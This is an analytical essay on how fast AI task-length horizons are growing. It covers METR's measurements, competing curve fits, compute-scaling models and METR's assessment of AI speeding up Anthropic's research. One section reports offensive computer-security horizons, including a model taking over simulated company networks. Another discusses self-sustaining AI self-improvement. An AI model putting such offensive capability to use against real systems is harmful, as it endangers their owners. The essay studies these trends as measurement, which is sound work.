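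Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about progress that comes from several technologies in turn. They multiply k logistic curves whose inflections are evenly spaced. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the curves' logarithms, each of which rises steadily until that curve's inflection and then flattens. All k curves therefore contribute to growth at first, then k − 1, and so on until none does. With three curves whose inflections are four units of time apart, the product doubles about 16 times in the four units before the first inflection, 12 times between the first and second, 6 times between the second and third, and only once after the third.

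On a logarithmic scale, this product looks nearly straight over any short stretch, although it bends gently downward from the first inflection on. Progress that seems exponential can therefore end soon after the last technology matures. But the theorem also implies that the doubling time lengthens each time a technology matures, while METR's has shortened. The fitted formula can produce a speed-up because reasoning adds nothing until it appears. The theorem omits this delayed start, so it supports the possibility of a plateau better than it explains the recent speed-up.

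### Later horizons against the predicted ceilings

Later measurements are a good test of this model, because the ceiling of a logistic curve is exactly twice its value at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), gives METR's horizons from either side of 6 June 2025 as 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. METR's study gives 110 minutes for o3 rather than 92. The ceiling should therefore be between 3.1 and 3.7 hours.

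Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling in Ge and colleagues' paper. The Decoder reported its horizon on the same original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes, a figure METR had published on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. One noisy measurement isn't enough to reject a curve, but the next ones were further above it. METR's newer tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at no more than 5.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in the spring.

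The model with two abilities allowed more growth. Its projection stayed close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off. At seven months per doubling, that trend gives 5 to 7 hours in July 2026 on the original tasks, or 8 to 11 hours with the same 55% adjustment. Both Claude models exceeded this before the projected plateau. The ceiling would be at most about twice the adjusted July estimate, or 16 to 22 hours, because in June 2026 reasoning would have been halfway to its own ceiling and base ability would have almost stopped growing. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is about twice that ceiling.

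The figure for Astra is second-hand, and a few months is a short time in which to detect a plateau. Still, METR's November 2026 update doesn't suggest one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's report that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

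Ge and colleagues seem to have been right about base ability between 2023 and 2025 but wrong about what came next. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text before they receive further training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, finds little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then large gains from GPT-5.3 onward. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

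Tests in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning also suggest that base ability is growing again. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that the time horizon on such tests could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes already. That estimate is uncertain because Astra solved so many of the tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

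These results refute the two fitted curves, but a later plateau remains possible. If the inflection came today, with the horizon at 40 hours, the ceiling would be 80 hours, and measurements to date would look much the same. Each further doubling without a slowdown raises the lowest ceiling that fits the data. Ge and colleagues say that under their model, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and that a fitted curve cannot predict this. The possibility of new breakthroughs also makes the S-curve idea hard to test, because anyone can explain continued growth by adding another S-curve.

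### Faster than exponential growth

In an appendix to their study, quoted by the blog emptysqua.re, Kwa and colleagues argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ever built. An AGI that can do every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, would have an infinite X% horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to start growing faster than exponentially before AGI arrives.

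The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish when the change would happen. The horizon could double every four months until the last year and then shoot up. Most practical purposes also don't require an infinite horizon, since a 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours. A 40-hour horizon would reach that length after only 11 doublings, which would take less than four years at four months each. A system with an infinite 50% horizon could also still fail half of all tasks, including short ones.

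Forecasters often model this acceleration by making each doubling shorter than the last. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, then infinitely many doublings take

d + d(1 − r) + d(1 − r)² + … = d/r

months. With d = 4 and r = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With r = 5% it takes 80 months. A forecast of this kind therefore depends heavily on r, which is difficult to measure because METR's horizons are so noisy.

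*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve for the length of tasks AI can complete. According to Naam, the original forecast had AI completing software tasks that take people months by November 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread objected that the curve reached 4-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of that year, while the newly released GPT-5 reached only 25-minute tasks at that rate. Another commenter noted that AI scored 75% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, while the scenario called for 85% by the end of the month.

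The first objection held up at the end of 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of what the curve required. The shortfall then shrank. According to Naam's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve required. By November 2026 models were well behind the curve again. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, less than a quarter of a working month.

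*AI 2027* may have been too slow on a different milestone, AI's contribution to AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers that contribution to be several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's researchers have since revised their forecasts. The record so far is evidence against the original curve's dates, but it is consistent with a milder acceleration.

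### The speed-up since 2024

METR's doubling time has clearly become shorter since 2019, but it is less clear when and how this happened. The horizons reported earlier give these doubling times from one leading model to another:

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 105 times | 7.3 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 17 times | 5.7 months |
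| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 times | 2.9 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 times | 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3.3 times | 4.0 months |

The last three rows are too uncertain to show a trend across those three. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the doubling time in the fourth row could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.2 months.

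Noise is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, however. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's level, they would have reached about two hours by February 2026. Starting from the top of GPT-4's confidence interval would raise that to only about four hours, while the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours. The change is fairly recent. In March 2025, METR still found that the growth rate since 2023 was within 11% of the rate since 2019.

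Errors in the human times don't seem to be responsible either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while treating each task's human time as uncertain and taking failed human attempts into account. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, far too little to turn seven months into four. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

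The UK government's AI Security Institute has found a similar speed-up on its own computer-security tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon on these tasks doubled every 8 months. Three months later it estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded this faster trend. The institute couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend, partly because the two models completed nearly all of its longest tasks.

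A one-off jump in the horizon moves every forecast date earlier by the same number of months, because the horizon then goes on doubling at the old rate. A shorter doubling time moves distant dates much more than near ones. The speed-up has lasted through several generations of models from different companies, so a single jump in 2024 doesn't explain it.

The measurements fit both a sudden speed-up in 2024 and a gradual acceleration since 2019. A curve on which the first doubling takes 7.5 months and each later one is 4% shorter comes within about a factor of two of every horizon in METR's series. So does exponential growth with a doubling time of about seven months until the beginning of 2024 and four months afterwards. The two predict nearly the same horizon a year from now and differ by a factor of only four or five after three years, so with intervals as wide as METR's, it may take years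 to tell them apart. But the gradually accelerating curve reaches infinity around 2034, which exponential growth never does.

The evidence for a further speed-up since late 2025 comes mainly from models that the public can't use. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, and thezvi gives an interval of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. As thezvi concedes, one can argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

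### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that combines many tests can show whether the speed-up is limited to METR's tasks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses a method that Ho and co-authors set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) for joining many tests into one scale, so that a test can drop out when it is saturated without ending the series. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the model's expected score on the test is

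1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is METR's success curve with capability in place of the logarithm of the horizon. No model has to take every test. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is, so older models that took only the easy test can be compared with newer ones that took only the hard one. The comparison assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability on every test.

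Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accelerated in April 2024. From then until December 2025, the best score rose about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch later measured 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows neither a plateau nor a clear second speed-up. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* similarly notes that Claude Mythos Preview stood out on METR's chart but was close to trend on the ECI.

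Naam cites a rough rule for converting the index into task length, in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and every four months at 15 points a year. These rates are close to the ones METR found before and after 2024, respectively. But the rule comes from the models that METR tested, so the agreement is good evidence that the break is real and weaker evidence for the exact doubling times.

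The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, two fields with many verifiable tasks. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a speed-up.

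The ECI alone can't be used to show that progress is exponential, because the scale of its points is arbitrary. The best score has risen nearly linearly since 2024, and converting points into hours turns that into exponential growth. Epoch could also make the growth exponential by replacing every score C with 2^(C/5) and adjusting the formula to match, which wouldn't change the models' order or their expected test scores. Lewis's objection to the time horizon therefore applies to the index too.

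This objection is weaker if the trend broke suddenly. The best models were at nearly the same level just before and just after April 2024, so smoothly stretching or compressing the scale at that level changes both rates by the same factor, and the later rate would still be almost twice the earlier one. If the change was gradual, a different scale could enlarge, shrink or remove it.

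## What drives the growth, and what could change its pace

The causes of the faster pace since 2024 may show whether it will last, which the measurements alone can't. The time horizon has grown because developers train each generation of models with far more computing power (compute) than the last and keep finding ways to use it more efficiently. Since late 2025, AI may also have become a significant cause by speeding up its developers' work.

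### Compute and efficiency

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Developers also improve their algorithms, so a newer model needs less compute to reach the same performance. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", and in its model the time horizon depends only on effective compute.

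To find out how it depends on effective compute, they used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so any difference in their horizons should come from compute. The results fitted a power law:

horizon ∝ (A × C)^0.454.

Under this formula, ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much, so returns diminish steeply. But if effective compute grows exponentially, so does the horizon. With training compute growing 4.5 times a year and efficiency 3.5 times, effective compute grows about 16 times and the horizon 3.5 times each year, which is a doubling time of just under seven months.

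The result matches METR's original seven months, mostly because Whitfill and colleagues calculated the efficiency figure of 3.5 from METR's trend, as the growth that compute couldn't account for. A similar 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors is more reassuring. But the efficiency figure is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37 times a year. The exponent is also uncertain, because it comes from only two model families. The researchers inferred most of these models' horizons from other tests, and the horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

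Efficiency also depends on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If efficiency grew any faster, ideas would become harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, which contributes through both training and research.

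### Reinforcement learning

This model does not easily explain the speed-up since 2024. By the same formula, a horizon that doubles every four months requires effective compute to grow nearly 100-fold a year. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency has to grow about 22-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. That rate is within the interval, but it suggests that a new factor is contributing.

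The most likely addition is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was an early model trained this way. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are not reasoning models of this type, so the exponent of 0.454 may not describe the gains from this method.

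The pattern across tests supports this explanation, since the speed-up Epoch AI found appeared in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, but not on WeirdML. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, also warns that METR measures coding, which AI companies concentrate on. The dates fit less well, because Epoch AI places the break in its index in April 2024, eight months before o1. However, that estimate relies on a few dozen noisy scores and could easily be off by several months.

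The faster growth from a new training method can also be temporary. If the method starts with 1% of the training budget and its share grows tenfold a year, it takes up the whole budget after two years. From then on, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons* included a similar scenario, in which the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. There is no sign of that slowdown in the 3.6-month doubling time reported for the newest models.

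Data could also limit progress. Models have so far learned mainly from what people had already written. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that science and invention require new observations, and that progress would slow if models had to run physical experiments to keep improving. The post also notes that no such slowdown had appeared as models took on longer chains of actions. A slowdown would probably reach coding last, because computers can generate and check new programming problems without physical experiments.

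### If growth in compute slows

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute would grow 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold (halving an exponential growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly factor), and a horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight. They also tried a version in which researchers' labour matters as well as experiments. Staff numbers keep growing in that version (OpenAI's grew about 1.6-fold a year), so halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

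They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The projected delays are long:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the unbroken trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
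| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if returns to compute keep falling | 7 years |

The slowdown affects higher success rates and longer tasks more because models reach them later, when growth has already slowed. The last row assumes that the levelling-off among the largest Llama and Qwen models is real.

Part of this forecast is already out of date. On the seven-month trend, starting from GPT-5, the horizon would have reached a working week around the beginning of 2028. If the press account of GPT-6 Astra is right, it reached that length in September 2026, before the slowdown in compute was due to begin. The theory assumed that the horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, which later measurements contradict. The theory is still a good guide to the direction of compute's effect, but its dates are much less useful because some other cause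 has evidently been adding to the growth.

The simplest reason to expect a slowdown is money. Suppose each dollar buys a third more compute every year. For compute to grow 4.5 times a year, spending would then have to rise about 3.4 times a year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor four years later would cost about $130 billion. No company can keep that up for long unless its revenue grows nearly as fast.

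The supply of chips and power also limits growth, since a company can raise money faster than anyone can build a chip factory or a power station. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Edelman and Ho that compute growth will slow because lead times, the wait between deciding to build and having the machines running, are getting longer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that compute may also become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, as AI systems push up the price of chips, according to a summary in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. For a company with a fixed budget, a tenfold price rise would cancel about a year and a half of growth in compute at 4.5 times a year.

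### METR's study of Anthropic

All this assumes that people find the improvements. If AI does a growing share of that work, progress could speed up even if compute growth holds steady or slows. METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed outside attempt to measure whether this is happening.

METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal information from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staffing and efficiency, and records of how much code and research Anthropic's AI agents produced. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Their report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it.

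Most of the public evidence comes from a single index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. An earlier estimate, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

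The interval covers only statistical error. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind and catching up, or that it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did, in which case comparing scores across companies would understate its progress.

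METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to without that assistance. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that the acceleration didn't come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before.

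The evidence for the 80% is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence, such as the timing of the acceleration, is weak. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that the acceleration began about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but METR attributes much of the acceleration in the first few months to other causes. A better argument is that a hiring spree or a single research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but probably wouldn't have kept it going for a year.

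Employees' own estimates are higher than anything METR measured. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

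Anthropic broadly accepts the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The company had earlier put the speed-up lower, at a factor of less than 2 in its August risk report, while METR got 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Rodriguez. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of that report "overall understates" the acceleration.

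### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

Researchers improve efficiency, and efficiency is only one of the two factors in effective compute. Suppose efficiency and training compute have each contributed half of past progress. If training compute keeps its old pace, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for the total to double ((1 + 3)/2 = 2). But researchers' labour is also only one of the inputs to efficiency, because they need compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of efficiency gains is proportional to the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour. With u as the factor by which AI multiplies researchers'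 work, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 + √u) / 2.

| Researchers' work multiplied by | Efficiency grows faster by | Overall progress faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra gets a factor of 4 to 9 under a range of assumptions. She raises this to roughly 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. A factor of 10 means every researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is much more than a tenfold increase in staff would achieve.

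Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12 that employees reported. But anyone who finds a tenfold gain implausible could use the same arithmetic to argue against METR's estimate and conclude that AI has less than doubled the pace of progress. The best independent evidence on this point is Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic models, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. If code counts for a third of that output, for example, eight times as much code doubles it (8^(1/3) = 2).

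Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate is also a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a tenfold gain. But if the gain is only twofold, the overall pace of progress would rise by about 20%. The public evidence on researchers' productivity is therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a doubling of that pace.

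### Larger models, catching up and other explanations

Before METR's study, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible explanations for the jump in Anthropic's scores in early 2026. Anthropic had lagged on the Epoch Capabilities Index and might have caught up. It might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring forward gains that were due later. The models might have learned general skills for long tasks, which would lead to further gains. Or AI might have been speeding up Anthropic's research, though Todd doubted this at the time.

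Toby Ord has since applied the second of these explanations to METR's result. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and that without this jump progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This figure is unrelated to the 1.4 that METR got by including other companies' models.

The size of Ord's correction, about six months of progress, is plausible. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, five times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.1 times as long, which is equivalent to about four months of progress at the recent pace. If Anthropic also trained the larger model on five times as much data, it used 25 times as much compute, equivalent to eight or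 nine months. Both estimates overstate the jump, because some of that growth in compute would have happened anyway.

Ord's objection doesn't settle the matter, because METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and he did not. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic left in. Rodriguez also cites the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. This is some support for a real acceleration at Anthropic, but public data can't show how much of it AI caused.

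METR lists other reasons it might be wrong. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast, and the index consists mostly of verifiable tasks. METR could also be underestimating the change, because an index of test scores can miss progress. Rodriguez mentions that AI's scores on mathematics tests have hardly started rising faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. The public evidence best fits a real but uncertain acceleration of 1.3 to 2 times, with AI as one of its main causes.

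### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI's contribution to its own development is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for very different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and states that this has not happened yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, avoids the term and instead studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep speeding up progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs did not grow.

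A doubled pace doesn't meet this definition, since Anthropic's compute has been growing all along. Whitfill and colleagues' equations give a rough idea of what would. Hold compute constant and let AI do more research as it becomes more efficient. Each gain in efficiency makes the next one harder to find, but also adds to the labour available to find it. Progress accelerates only if the second effect is larger. With estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for OpenAI, in which labour has a weight of 0.67 against 0.33 for experiments and λ/β is 0.95, the condition is that every doubling of efficiency must multiply the amount of research work by more than

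2^(1/(0.67 × 0.95)) ≈ 3.

The polls at Anthropic show how hard it is to tell whether AI has reached this point. Employees' estimates of their productivity doubled in a few months. The feedback is strong enough to sustain itself if efficiency rose by less than about 55% in that time, but too weak if efficiency also doubled. Even if the employees' answers were reliable, an outsider would still need to know how fast efficiency grew.

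A METR research note (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its analysis. According to the note, an acceleration could fade if researchers ran short of data or of compute for training and experiments, or if models became better at AI research without becoming better at anything else. The evidence for these possibilities isn't overwhelming, according to the note, so a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

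More test scores would distinguish these explanations only slowly. If the speed-up was entirely a one-off jump, Anthropic will have made about 2.9 years' worth of progress at its old pace in the two years to October 2027. The figure would be 3.3 years on Ord's reading, 3.8 if progress continues at a steady 1.9 times the old pace, and higher if feedback keeps getting stronger. Because the interval on the present estimate of the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, even a second year of data may not distinguish 3.3 from 3.8.

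The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance would be better evidence of what caused the speed-up. If the cause was larger training runs, the compute needed should have kept falling at its old rate. If AI is speeding up research, it should have fallen two to three times as fast since late 2025, on Cotra's estimate. AI companies know these figures for their own models and could publish them without revealing how they achieved the reductions. If they don't, a test will come when growth in compute slows. Growth in the time horizon should then slow nearly in proportion if compute is the main cause, and much less if AI has taken over a large part of the research.

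## How the pace differs between fields

The time horizon in a field shows how capable AI currently is there, and the doubling time shows how quickly that capability is improving. The two can vary independently, so AI may be improving quickly in a field where it is still far behind.

The doubling time turns a gap between two horizons into a wait. If a field's horizon is g times shorter than another's and doubles every d months, it will reach the other's present level in

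d × log₂ g

months. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. At 4 months per doubling that is a little under two years, and at 20 months it is more than nine. The leading field keeps moving in the meantime. If its horizon doubles every 4 months and the other's every 20, the gap between them grows about fivefold each year.

### METR's comparison

In July 2025 METR made the first broad attempt to measure both numbers outside its own software tasks. It chose nine existing tests that had public scores for many leading models and some information on how long the tasks take people.

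Most of the public scores were a single percentage for a whole test, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. It also allowed for guessing. If c is the chance of guessing a multiple-choice question correctly, the chance of success is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

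OSWorld, for example, tests how well models operate ordinary desktop programs. According to Epoch AI, people succeed at about 73% of its tasks and take a median of 112 seconds, while the best system at the time of its 2025 article scored 42.5%. METR divides human times by the human success rate to account for the added difficulty of tasks that people often fail, which gives about 155 seconds here. If every task had this length, a score of 42.5% would mean a horizon of 155 × 2^(−0.30/0.6), or just under two minutes.

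METR's results fall into three groups:

| Field | Source of the human times | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and coding | Experts' notes, exam timings, one researcher's own times | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | Recordings of people doing the tasks | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Distance driven, at assumed speeds | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

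Time horizons for work on a screen differed between fields by a factor of 100 or more in some cases, while most doubling times were within a factor of about three of each other. Software was in the middle of the leading group for both horizon and doubling time. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The individual numbers are rough. For one mathematics test, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems. For coding contests, he used 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on how long they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. These times are accurate enough to establish a 50-fold gap, but not to determine whether a horizon doubles every three months or every five.

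Another weakness of METR's shortcut is that it assumes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When METR tested it on its own software tasks, whose horizons it already knew, the estimates were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. But on the coding contests, success falls much more steeply with length than the shortcut assumes, so high scores led to horizon estimates that were far too long, and progress looked faster than it was.

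### Computer security

Outside general software, computer security has the most independent estimates of the pace of progress. The tasks usually require a model to find a weakness in a system and exploit it.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) was an early attempt to apply METR's method to five existing tests. The human times were largely AI-assisted estimates, each model had one attempt per task, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more careful collection of tasks, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI timed experts on over a third of these tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six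 months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt, 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

The early attempt and the Lyptus study differ by a factor of 30 in the horizon but hardly at all in the doubling time. Progress in the models explains only part of the difference in horizon. METR published the method in March 2025 and Lyptus tested models from February 2026, so the two sets of models are at most about a year apart. At Lyptus's pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 4.3 in a year, which leaves a factor of about seven for differences in tasks and set-up. The level of a horizon is therefore much less reliable than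 its rate of growth, even within one field.

How much work a model may do on each task matters almost as much. Lyptus first limited models to two million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. When it raised the limit to ten million, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to ten months of progress. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

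AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software results at the same success rate. Leaving out any one model changes AISI's estimate little, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. To measure longer attacks, AISI uses two simulated company networks without active defences. A later version of Mythos Preview took over one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

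A model can also jump ahead in one field more than in others, as Mythos Preview did in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security tests into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. On the general Epoch Capabilities Index, it was close to trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead on the security index. A forecast for computer security based on the general index would have missed most of Mythos Preview's jump.

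### Computer use

A model that uses a computer the way people do has to read the screen as an image and move the mouse. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures of early models and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, even where the model had planned the right steps. METR notes that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena, a test of website tasks where models could read the page's underlying structure as text.

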